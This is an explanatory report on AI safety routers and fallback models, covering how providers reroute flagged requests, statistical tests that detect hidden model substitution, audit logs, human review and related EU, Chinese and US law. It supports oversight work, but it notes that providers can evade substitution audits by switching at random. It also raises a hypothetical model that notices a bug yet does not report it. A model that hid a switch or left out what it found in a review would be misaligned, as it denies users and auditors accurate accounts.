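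If the evaluator hasn't set up a fallback, a refusal usually scores zero, like a wrong answer. Inspect can instead treat it as an error, so it doesn't count as a failed attempt. When a fallback does answer, UK AISI says the category of the refusal is lost, so the evaluator can see that Opus 4.8 took over but not which classifier caused it. Anthropic's documentation describes a marker that includes the category, so one of the two sources is probably out of date.

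### How outsiders can test for a substitute

Inspect can only record the switches that Anthropic reports. Researchers have developed tests for people who don't trust the provider's records, mainly out of concern that a company could save money by secretly using a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines substitution to include using a smaller model, one from another family or a fine-tuned version of the advertised model. That covers at least one of the methods Anthropic had planned to use on Fable 5.

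The simplest tests check a trait that differs between models. For example, models divide text into tokens differently, and APIs report the number of tokens. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) sent the same test prompts before and after a simulated switch from one model, GLM-5.3, to another, Kimi K3. The token count matched the expected count before the switch and differed from it by 71 to 73 tokens afterward. This method would miss a substitute that divides text the same way, or a model weakened by steering.

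Another way to tell which model answered is to ask for random output, because models tend to give different "random" answers. *SLICE* (2026) collected 28,000 replies per model to each of two such prompts. Each model's most common reply was one the other almost never gave, so a single reply was strong evidence of which model had written it. The study used real replies but simulated the routing.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a harder problem. Honest providers' answers differ even without substitution because they run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The test therefore looks for a few odd answers in a batch instead of a change that affects all of them.

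The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the API. At each token *t*, the surprise *s_t* is high if the copy considered that token unlikely. The test subtracts the average surprise *H_t* that the copy's own choices would produce, adds up the differences, and divides by their expected spread:

*z* = Σ(*s_t* − *H_t*) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here σ_t² is the variance of the surprise at each token. The test then picks the temperature that brings the sum of the *z* scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

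The test wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time across 26 real services. The table shows how often it detected a substitute in simulated mixtures of answers, using 200 requests.

| Advertised model → substitute | Type of request | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B → DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short answers | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B → smaller Gemma model | Ordinary use | 95% | 100% | 100% |
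| Qwen3.8-27B → Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | Ordinary use | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B → Qwen3.6-27B, developer's own service | Ordinary use | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows involve the same substitute from different services, so a test that works well in one setting can fail almost completely in another. Safety fallbacks often substitute an older version of the same model.

Other tests need a larger share of substituted answers. *KBF* (2026), which compares answers to fixed questions with a reference, reached 95% detection only when 22 to 55% of requests went to a model of a similar class, or 15 to 34% to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the models match, every rank should be equally likely. In API-TAIL's comparison, an adapted version of this test never detected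 substitution at a 10% rate. That comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but the 2025 paper also notes earlier findings that providers can evade audits by substituting at random.

These audits would be a poor way to find a hidden safety router. API-TAIL needs the weights of the advertised model, which outsiders don't have for Fable 5 or ChatGPT. It also counts some added system prompts as honest settings, so it might not flag the prompt modification that Anthropic had planned. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic, a random sample of 200 requests has only about a 6% chance of including an affected one.

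Safety routers also choose requests by their content. An auditor who asks for a random number won't trigger a classifier that detects work on AI chips, so the requested model will answer every time. The auditor could send only questions about AI chips, but would need answers from an unweakened Fable 5 for comparison. Outsiders would have had none, because Anthropic planned to weaken answers to such questions from the first day. ChatGPT's users found the 2025 router without statistics, because the app's data included the other model's name.

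Even when a test finds a different model, it can't show who made the switch. Many companies reach models through gateways, and *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) found one that moved requests to another provider after an error while returning the usual success code. Another tool turned off the safety filters on Google's Gemini without logging it. An honest provider's notice can therefore fail to reach the user. By 15 October 2026, maintainers had fixed seven of the 26 problems the researchers had publicly reported.

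### How much to tell the user

Users and researchers can't reliably detect hidden routing, so they depend on the provider to report it. Providers can choose from several levels of notice or combine them.

| Level of notice | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| None when it happens | Fable 5's original safeguard for AI development | That anything has changed |
| On request | ChatGPT's router in September 2025 | When the user should ask |
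| Label on the answer | Claude apps | What triggered the switch |
| Machine-readable record | Anthropic's API | Any notice to the end user, unless the developer adds one |
| Reason | Refusal categories in Anthropic's API | Which words triggered the classifier |
| Choice to stop | Claude apps with automatic switching turned off | The requested model's answer |

A label is enough to show someone reading a chat that a request was rerouted, but a program that runs overnight needs a record because nobody is there to see the label. Companies that build on the API need both, since their software reads the record and they have to inform their own users. Even if no law required disclosure, a provider would have little reason to offer less. An attacker can learn from the label that a request was flagged, but a refusal would reveal the same thing.

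Telling users why a request was rerouted involves more of a trade-off. A biologist who learns that the biology classifier flagged a request can reword it or apply for vetted access, instead of wondering whether an attached file looked like malware. But an attacker also learns which classifier to work around. Naming a broad category such as "biology" seems a reasonable compromise, because honest users can see what kind of problem they have without being shown the exact words that caused it.

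Letting users stop a switch gives attackers no more information than the label already does. It also prevents the mixture of models that troubled evaluators. Claude app users and API developers can both make this choice, but according to the system card, some Claude interfaces switch automatically and don't let users change this.

ChatGPT's safety router needs a gentler notice. Lex complained that OpenAI's talk of "acute distress" treated everyone it rerouted as a possible crisis case. If a banner gave that reason, someone who had only thanked the chatbot would read that they might be in crisis, and someone who really was in distress could feel accused. OpenAI could put the model's name on the answer and the explanation behind a link, so that users would know about the switch and could choose whether to read the reason.

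## Records, appeals and human review

Users learn from a notice that a filter or router acted on their request, but to contest the decision they also need a record of it and someone who can change it. Auditors use such records to check for errors across thousands of requests, and a human reviewer may need one to decide a single case. A filter's record can be short because its decision is yes or no, while a router's record must also cover where the request went and what happened there.

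### What the record should contain

Suppose the developer's request for a code review scored 0.7 against a threshold of 0.6, and a filter refused it. An auditor who has the request, the classifier's version, the score and the outcome can rerun that version and check whether the filter applied the threshold correctly. The version matters because providers keep changing their classifiers. Anthropic replaced its biology classifier in August 2026, so running a request refused in July through the new one would reveal little about the original decision.

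If a router sent the request to GPT-5.2 instead, the auditor needs four more fields.

| Field | Filter | Router | What it helps someone check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, with an ID and time | Yes | Yes | Which request the decision concerned |
| Version of the rule or classifier | Yes | Yes | Which rule applied at the time |
| Score and threshold | Yes | Yes | Whether the system followed the rule |
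| Outcome | Yes | Yes | Whether the request went ahead |
| Destination | No | Yes | Which model or person handled it |
| Reason for the destination | No | Yes | Whether risk, cost or an overload caused the switch |
| Instructions and tools | No | Yes | What the destination had to work with |
| Final answer | No | Yes | Whether the user lost anything |

The request and the answer are the riskiest fields to keep. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out that an audit log contains the sensitive data it is supposed to protect. They suggest storing the log in two parts, so that auditors could read the facts about each decision freely but would need a specific incident to justify opening the text of the request and answer.

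Customers currently receive much less information than the table lists. Anthropic's example of a refusal includes a category and an explanation, but no score or classifier version. A customer can count refusals by category but can't check whether a particular one was correct. According to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the API also gives the same stop reason whether a classifier blocked the request or the model declined it. Customers can tell the two cases apart by the category, so when it is empty, they may not know which component to complain about.

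OpenAI added a rerouting record to Codex in February 2026. The code change, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, gives the record fields for the original model, the replacement, the reason, the conversation and the turn. The only reason it allowed was high-risk cyber activity. According to a note in *codex-protocol* (2026), OpenAI might later use the same notification for other purposes, such as managing capacity. Developers would then need the reason field to tell whether a request was rerouted for suspected hacking or because a server was busy.

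### Why the answer alone is not enough

Suppose the developer receives a code review that misses a serious bug. A router may have sent the request to GPT-5.2, which wrote the review. GPT-5.3-Codex may instead have written it and either overlooked the bug or noticed it but not reported it because of its training. The developer can't tell from the text of the review which of these happened.

Matin (2026), in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning (#11964)*, describes how Codex compares the model name reported by OpenAI's server with the one the user requested, and shows a warning if they differ. Codex doesn't try to infer the model from the answer. The server can also report a change partway through an answer, in which case two models wrote the text.

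A record of which model answered a request doesn't explain why that model was chosen. Olowe and Chitnis's *Policy-Governed LLM Routing with Intent Matching for Instrument Laboratories* (2026) describes a gateway they built at the University of Edinburgh for students who ask an AI system for help with electronics experiments. The gateway compares each question with a library of 89 common ones, and a close enough match suggests which model to use and how much help to give. The gateway may override the suggestion if the student's budget has run out, an instructor has fixed the student to one model, or a follow-up question should stay with the model that answered the last one. A student could therefore get the cheap local model for several unrelated reasons.

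The gateway logs the reason in words, such as "budget limit enforced". It also logs the matching library entries with their similarity scores, any instructions it added to the prompt, and a digital fingerprint of those instructions. An instructor can use this log to answer a student who challenges a decision.

Olowe and Chitnis replayed 100 questions through the gateway. It sent 75 to the local model, and the run cost 66% less than sending all 100 to the premium model. The gateway chose the library's preferred model for 96% of the easy questions but only 68% of the advanced ones, a difference they traced to gaps in the library. They had written the questions to fit the library, so new questions would probably go to the wrong model more often.

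In simulations with invented students, 13% of turns failed an automated check on the added instructions, even under the strictest policy. A log of only the router's added instructions would have been misleading for those turns, so a router should also record whether its instructions took effect.

### Keeping records during a failure

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger gateway at PayPal, which more than 12,000 developers use. It runs on Envoy, an open-source program for directing network traffic. One service checks identity, access rules and budgets before a request leaves the company. If that service breaks, the gateway fails closed and rejects the request. A second service measures traffic, and if it breaks, the gateway fails open and lets requests continue. PayPal reasons that access rules have to hold during an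 outage, but a monitoring fault shouldn't stop everyone's work.

The measurements are separate from the permanent record. PayPal used to hold usage records in memory before sending them on, and lost some without noticing when the queue filled up or a user disconnected early. Envoy itself now writes a record of every request, including rejected ones. A crash can still lose a few seconds of entries.

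This record shows who used which model, when, and at what cost. It omits the prompt, the answer and the policy version, although an auditor could probably work out the version from the time, because the gateway logs every policy change separately. The record is enough to investigate spending or a leaked password, but not to decide whether a refusal was fair.

Failing open also suits some records better than others. PayPal loses only a data point if the statistics for a routine coding request disappear, but if the record of a large payment disappears, nobody can later prove who approved it. An operator should block actions like large payments when it can't log them.

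### One rule, one outcome, one owner

Filters are easier to hold to account when their rules are clear. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a way of translating written rules into controls that software can apply. Each control becomes a list of seven items:

*κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩*

Koch's rules specify the person or agent acting (*a*), the action (*x*), the resource it affects (*r*), the condition (*φ*), the decision (*δ*), the evidence to keep (*ε*) and the accountable owner (*o*). One example is a rule, owned by the procurement department, that only approved suppliers may receive purchase orders. Before an AI agent places an order, the software checks whether the supplier is on a list, allows or denies the order, and signs a record of the check. A supplier that complains can dispute only whether its name should have been on the list.

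Koch recommends this treatment when software can observe the relevant facts beforehand, the rule needs little interpretation, and correcting a mistake afterward would be too late. A requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" does not meet these conditions, so he leaves it to audits and human review. He has not tried the method in a working system.

A classifier for dual-use biology also has one outcome and one owner, but it has no rule that a user could check. A biologist whose request scores 0.7 can't point to a wrong entry on a list. Much of the accountability that people credit to filters therefore comes from precise rules, which a router can also apply.

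Even simple filters become harder to challenge when a company combines many of them. Kaptein and colleagues propose giving each rule *j* a probability *π_j* that an action would break it, and then calculating the chance that the action breaks at least one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π_1*)(1 − *π_2*)…

If ten rules each give a probability of 5%, *v* is about 40%. The system might then block the action even though no single rule came close to blocking it, and the user would have no single owner to appeal to.

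Operators can also choose to hide a denial. If a PayPal employee requests a model they aren't allowed to use, they get the same "not found" message as for a model that doesn't exist. The real reason goes into a log that only operators can read. This keeps unreleased models secret, but employees can't appeal a denial they don't know about. PayPal is more open about spending limits. Every response shows how much of the limit the employee has used and when it resets.

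### Sending doubtful cases to someone with authority

A router can send a case to a human reviewer before the decision takes effect, while an appeal against a filter starts only after the refusal. In some appeals, no one reviews the original decision. According to Vaughan, OpenAI lifted its account-wide rerouting in Codex after an identity check or a wait, without anyone having to decide whether the original flags were right.

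*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) presents a system called Cognitive Core that builds review into its decision process. Seck tested it on appeals by patients whose health insurer had refused in advance to pay for a treatment. The system gathers evidence, reaches a decision, argues against that decision, and then assigns the case to one of four tiers. In the lowest tier, the decision takes effect automatically. In the next, it also takes effect automatically, but people later check a 10% sample. In the two highest tiers, "gate" and "hold", the software suspends the case until a reviewer with the right authority accepts it and approves the decision. The system can raise a case's tier but never lower it.

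Cognitive Core writes every step to a ledger as it works. Each entry *c_i* gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

*h_i* = SHA256(*h_{i−1}* ‖ *c_i*)

If someone later edits an entry, its hash no longer matches and the chain breaks there. Someone who controls the whole ledger could still recalculate every later hash, so an auditor should keep a copy of a recent hash somewhere the operator can't reach.

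Seck compared Cognitive Core with two simpler systems, ReAct and Plan-and-Solve, on 11 appeals. He reports that Cognitive Core decided 10 correctly and the others 6 and 5, but his results for the individual cases add up to 9, 5 and 4. His main claim is that Cognitive Core made no "silent errors", meaning wrong decisions that take effect without any signal for human review. The individual results support this, because the system suspended both cases it got wrong.

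However, Cognitive Core suspended seven of the 11 cases. Suspending seven at random would have caught both errors 38% of the time (7/11 × 6/10). The comparison with the other systems is also weak evidence. Their prompts offered four possible decisions, none of which was to pause for a reviewer, so all their errors were bound to be silent. Seck chose the cases to expose weaknesses that he had designed Cognitive Core to fix, and no human reviewer took part.

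Logs should record a system's reasoning and its decision separately, because the two can conflict. In one appeal, both simpler systems correctly found that the patient did not meet the insurer's criteria, but approved the treatment anyway. An auditor who read only their reasoning would have assumed that they had denied it.

Routing also lets an organisation name an owner for each pipeline. In the Edinburgh gateway, instructors maintain the question library, and teaching assistants decide whether a student may see a complete solution. The log includes an ID for each approval, so if a student gets a full solution during an assessed exercise, the log shows whether an assistant approved it or the router did not send it for approval. If the records are poor, this division of work makes it easier to avoid blame, because the owners of the router and the pipeline can blame each other.

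### Approval is a step in a policy

Human review leaves open which cases a person should see, what information they should get, and what their approval permits. In a paper subtitled "Policies on Paths", Kaptein and colleagues argue that a policy has to settle these questions, and that human approval is an action a policy can call for but cannot be the policy itself. They offer a conceptual argument without experiments, and two of them work for Kyvvu, which develops this kind of software.

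An AI agent's "path" is the sequence of steps it has taken so far. Before each new step, a policy estimates the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, its path, the proposed action, and facts shared between agents, such as who has opened confidential files. The software can then allow the action, steer the agent (for example, by asking a person), or block the action and end the task.

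One policy applies when a high-risk agent tries to act outside the organisation, such as by sending an email. It returns 1, meaning a certain violation, if the path contains no human approval. Once someone approves, the approval is added to the path and the policy returns 0. Taken literally, though, the rule needs only one approval anywhere in the path, so approval of a harmless first email would also cover a damaging second one.

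PayPal has a way to close this gap for a different kind of approval, a department's request to change a spending cap. The gateway can tie the approval to the exact change the reviewer saw, so it detects any later edit. Nobody can approve their own request, and a reviewer who rejects one has to explain why.

Kaptein and colleagues also point out that harm can happen before anyone asks for approval. An agent may have combined data from two departments that must not share it, or reached the approval point through a series of steps that each look harmless. Other problems arise after approval. In simulated robot tests reported in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), methods that checked actions only in advance detected none of the violations that developed while the robot was working, while continuous monitoring detected 61.3%.

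### An order above the spending limit

Another of Koch's rules requires human approval for purchases above €5,000. Suppose an office manager asks a purchasing agent to order six workstations at €1,200 each, for a total of €7,200. A filter denies the order, while a router holds it and asks the head of facilities. In Koch's list, the decision *δ* changes from "deny" to "escalate", and the evidence *ε* grows. The two log entries might look like this (all details are invented):

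| Field | Denial | Routing to an approver |
|---|---|---|
| Request | No. 1042, 5 October, 10:02 | No. 1042, 5 October, 10:02 |
| Requested by | Office manager, through the purchasing agent | Office manager, through the purchasing agent |
| Action | Order six workstations from an approved supplier | Order six workstations from an approved supplier |
| Rule and owner | Spending limit, version 3; head of procurement | Spending limit, version 3; head of procurement |
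| Amount and limit | €7,200; €5,000 | €7,200; €5,000 |
| Outcome | Denied, 10:02 | Held, 10:02; approved, 11:47 |
| Destination | None | Head of facilities |
| Reason for destination | None | Holds the budget and may approve up to €20,000 |
| Instructions and tools | None | Agent may place this order once, unchanged |
| Shown to the approver | None | The order, three quotes, past orders from this supplier |
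| Approver's comment | None | "Replaces machines that no longer get security updates" |
| Final result | No order; manager sees the limit and the rule's owner | Order placed at 11:48, identical to the approved version |

An auditor can check the denial in seconds, because 7,200 is more than 5,000. The office manager can check it too but gains little, because the rule worked correctly and the manager needs an exception. The manager will probably email the head of facilities, who may place the order by hand, and the approval will then be recorded in an email instead of the log.

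The second entry keeps the exception on record. An auditor can confirm that the right person approved the order and that the agent didn't change it afterwards. Whether the workstations were worth buying is still a matter of judgement, but the auditor knows whom to ask and what that person saw.

Neither design stops the manager from placing two orders for three workstations each. Each order costs €3,600, which is under the limit. To catch this, the rule would have to take earlier orders into account, for example by adding up all orders from one supplier over 30 days. It would then hold the second order, but the agent would already have spent half the money on the first. If the manager used two agents, the rule would have to count both agents' orders.

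### How much reviewers can handle

A company might make a few large purchases a day, but an AI provider has far more flagged requests. The detector in the earlier example flagged about 20,900 of a million requests. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,740 hours, or a day's work for nearly 220 people. PayPal's gateway alone handles millions of requests a day. Routing flagged requests to a person is realistic only if a more precise rule first reduces their number.

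Reviewers with too many cases hurry. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches, so a doctor had formally reviewed every case. Cigna disputed the report.

Speed targets can encourage the same behaviour. The Edinburgh simulation assumed that two teaching assistants would make 95% of their decisions within 60 seconds. That may be enough time for a question about a circuit, but it would be far too short for one of Seck's insurance appeals, where the software alone took more than five minutes in every run he gives times for.

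Reviewers may trust the system too much. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed problems that the aid didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. A reviewer who sees the system's recommendation first is under similar pressure to agree, though reading an appeal differs from monitoring a flight.

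Approval rates don't show how carefully reviewers read requests. Only about one in 22 of the flagged requests in the example is harmful, so a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right about 95% of the time. An operator can check reviewers by adding test cases with known answers to the queue and counting how many each reviewer catches. It can also log how long the reviewer had each case open. The Edinburgh gateway logs how long a student waited for approval, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone read the request.

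A second opinion has limited value because reviewers can disagree. Two clinicians grading the same ChatGPT answer for OpenAI disagreed about a quarter of the time. If reviewers of appeals disagree as often, the outcome of many appeals would depend on who reviewed them.

Organisations can use their reviewers' time better by having them check rules as well as individual requests. At PayPal, when one person approves a new spending cap for a department, the cap applies to every later request from that department. Before enforcing a new rule, the gateway can run it as a shadow deployment and log the requests the rule would have blocked. A reviewer can then spend an hour checking a sample of those requests and correct the rule before it affects anyone.

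## What laws require: blocking, referral, notice or a human

Providers made most of the choices described so far voluntarily. Laws in the European Union, China and two US states now settle some of them, mainly for sexual images and conversations about suicide. Depending on the subject, a provider may have to prevent an output, refer a person to help, keep a record or give notice. None of these laws requires a provider to answer a risky request with a less capable model.

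### Images a system must not produce

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds two bans to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

Suppose someone uploads a colleague's holiday photo to a general image tool and asks it to remove her clothes. The company that offers the tool breaks the law if it intended the tool for such images, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A single unusual result therefore probably doesn't count as reproducible, but a prompt that works every time would be strong evidence. The company must plan for users who bypass its safeguards, unless bypassing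 them requires significant technical changes to the system.

The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards that a provider could use, including refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. The law therefore requires a result and leaves the mechanism to the provider. Routing is not among the examples, but they do not rule it out. Sending the request to a less capable model does not solve the problem, because an image of the colleague from an old model is as illegal as one from a new model. A router would help only if the destination model also reliably refused.

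The regulation does not specify an acceptable error rate. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, while the preamble also accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so a filter that nobody updates would eventually fail to meet the requirements. To measure what a filter misses, testers must try to make the system produce illegal material. For child abuse material, the preamble allows such testing where national law provides a defence for it, so whether testing is allowed may differ between member states.

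The bans don't cover cartoons, clothing try-on tools that leave intimate parts covered, or medical images made with the patient's consent. But a filter can't determine from a photo whether the person consented. Under the preamble, providers of tools intended for intimate images are expected to build in a way to collect and prove consent. Providers of general image tools can avoid that work by blocking every realistic nude, and the bans don't penalise them for this.

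### China's limit on wrongful refusals

China's security standard for generative AI limits wrongful refusals. The technical document TC260-003, from February 2024, describes two collections of at least 500 test questions each, one of questions a model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each collection. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. The document became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

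With samples of 300, a model can pass the Chinese test after answering 15 forbidden questions and refusing 15 permitted ones. Allowing 15 forbidden answers would be far too lenient if the questions were about nerve agents. The permitted questions are close to forbidden subjects, where a filter makes most of its mistakes, so allowing 15 refusals is less lenient than it seems next to the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's classifiers flagged on Sonnet 4.5.

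Together, the two limits stop a provider from passing by refusing everything sensitive. They also make a fallback model somewhat useful, because if a detector wrongly flags a question about Chinese history and a second model answers it, the service has not refused. The service still fails on any forbidden question that either model answers.

### Referral to a helpline

California and New York regulate companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, bars operators from running one without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Article 47 of New York's General Business Law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address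 users' suicidal thoughts, including by referring those users to a crisis service.

A filter with a helpline number in its fixed message could satisfy the referral duty in both states. Neither law requires providers to route the request to a person or to a more careful model, as OpenAI chose to do for ChatGPT in 2025. This minimal requirement has the advantage that small companies can meet it too.

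In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while in New York the attorney general brings the case. From July 2027, Californian operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret without the number of mistaken referrals. An operator whose detector flags sad song lyrics would report more referrals than a careful competitor, and a reader could mistake the higher number for better protection.

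### The human takeover that China dropped

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025) sought comment in December 2025 on a draft that went further. If a user explicitly said they would kill or injure themselves, Article 11 required a person to take over the conversation and the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

The final rules have been in force since 15 July 2026, and they no longer contain the takeover. The full text is available in Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's translation. Article 13 now distinguishes two situations:

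- **Extreme mood swings:** the provider must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help.
- **A clear threat to life or health, or a major financial loss:** the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

If a user tells a companion app that they have the pills in front of them, the draft would have required an employee to take over the chat. The final text allows the model to keep responding while the provider calls the user's sister. The draft also required the provider's safety assessment to cover cases of human takeover, which the final text replaces with "intervention management". Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* also reports that the takeover requirement was removed, and describes the change as part of a more pragmatic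 approach.

The likely objection to the takeover is its cost. If users of Chinese companion apps mention suicide as often as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, an app with 10 million weekly users would have about 15,000 such conversations a week. Only some would meet the draft's stricter test, but the company would need trained staff on duty at all hours to handle them. The final text has a different drawback, which is that nobody has to check the detector's result before the provider contacts a relative. OpenAI's Trusted Contact uses reviewers for this check and covers only adults who sign up, whereas Article 12 of the Chinese rules requires providers to ask users for a guardian, an emergency contact or similar details at registration.

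The draft also required preset reply templates for high-risk situations, which amounts to a filter with a fixed message. The final text requires suitable content but no template, so a provider may let a model write the reply. The provider may also route the request to a more careful model, but does not have to.

For children, the rules come close to requiring a router. Under Article 14, a provider that identifies a user as a minor must switch the service to a minors' mode or take other measures set by the state, and must offer a way to complain. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can therefore contest the switch. The same article bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, and under-14s need a parent's consent for the rest.

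Fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. An order to suspend the service would hurt a large company much more.

### Which chatbots count as companions

Whether these duties apply to a general assistant depends on how each law defines a companion. California's definition covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. New York's covers chatbots designed to simulate a lasting relationship, partly by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. A general assistant with a memory could plausibly meet California's definition but not New York's. Both laws exclude customer service bots.

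The Chinese draft left the same uncertainty. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the draft's effect would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version applies to services that imitate a human personality and offer *continuing* emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets this as a targeted rule for companions, emotional care and virtual relationships.

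The rules exclude customer service, work assistants and study tools only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A homework app may therefore come under the rules, without its maker changing anything, if a student who started by asking about algebra ends up confiding in it every night. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) find that the definitions need improvement and propose a general definition with a list of examples.

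They also want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This matters for routing because an app company may send a distressed user's message to another company's model. The app company has the sister's phone number, but the model company may be better at detecting distress.

### Records and human oversight

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, including by overriding a result or stopping the system. The omnibus delays both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

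*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects to the delay because important safeguards will apply later. The European Union says that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date of August 2026 would have raised costs unjustifiably.

Adding a router to a general chatbot that reviews code does not make it high-risk, but a system that ranks job applicants usually is. Article 14 requires that someone be able to understand and overrule a high-risk system. It doesn't require an employer's system to send doubtful applications to a recruiter while accepting strong ones and rejecting weak ones. An employer could also comply with a plain filter and a competent supervisor. The Act's strictest rule on human review covers remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before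 anyone acts on it.

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly. When a router's operator replaces a retired fallback model, it changes which model assesses some applicants, but the regulation doesn't specify whether that is a significant change of design. If it is, routers will lose their exemption quickly, because providers retire models often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

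China's rules for companion services require providers to keep network logs. They also let users delete their chat history, so a provider has to work out which parts of a conversation it must keep in the log and which the user can delete.

Voluntary standards add little guidance on handling individual requests. Koch examined public descriptions of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. He concluded that they set goals such as accountability without providing rules that software could apply. An organisation can therefore follow such a framework and still have no meaningful controls on its AI agent as it acts.

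### Notice that AI is involved

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to far more services than the high-risk rules. Since 2 August 2026, its first paragraph has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The second paragraph requires a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that a system that was on the market before 2 August has until 2 December 2026 to add the mark, while a newer one had to carry it from the start.

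A router may connect AI systems that have different deadlines for marking their output. If a system released in September passes a request to one released in May, only the September system may have to mark its output before December. This depends largely on whether the law treats an app with several models as one system or several. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* says the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 were still a draft in July.

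The American and Chinese AI companion laws require repeated notices during long conversations. New York requires a reminder, at least every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human. China requires a reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use. If the user shows signs of dependence, China also requires a prominent notice that the content comes from AI.

The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, requires hosts to give reasons as well as notice. Under Article 17, which has applied to all hosting services since February 2024, a host must explain why it removed a user's post or demoted it so that fewer people see it. The duty applies when the host acts because the post is illegal or against its terms.

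Article 17 covers suspending a service "in whole or in part", so a Codex customer whose account OpenAI moved to GPT-5.2 could argue that OpenAI had suspended part of the service over suspected misuse. Rerouting a prompt to a weaker model fits the article's provision on demotion less well. The user does get a reduced service instead of a refusal, but demotion in Article 17 concerns how visible a person's content is, and a private prompt has no audience.

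That argument works only if the company is a host, meaning it stores information at its users' request. A chatbot stores conversations, but its main activity is writing new text. The omnibus gives the EU's AI Office authority over AI systems that "constitute" a very large online platform or search engine, so legislators evidently expect some to qualify. Qualifying as a search engine would not be enough to make Article 17 apply, because that article covers hosts.

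### No general right to know which model answered

These provisions give information to several different people.

| Provision | Who receives the information | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | The user | They are dealing with an AI system |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Anyone with software that reads the mark | AI generated or altered the content |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Whoever has access to the logs | What a high-risk system did |
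| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A person whose content or account a host restricts | What the host did and why |
| California's SB 243 | The user, and later the state | Where to get help; how many referrals the operator made |
| China's rules, Article 13 | The guardian or emergency contact | The user may be in danger |
| China's rules, Article 18 | The user | They are dealing with AI, not a person |

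None of these provisions creates a general right to know which model answered. Suppose a Codex user in Europe asks for GPT-5.3-Codex and gets a review from GPT-5.2. A notice that AI wrote the review would be accurate, and Article 50 requires nothing more specific. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to provide the marks and labels that identify a fallback in Claude or Codex, and the text of these provisions would allow either company to remove them.

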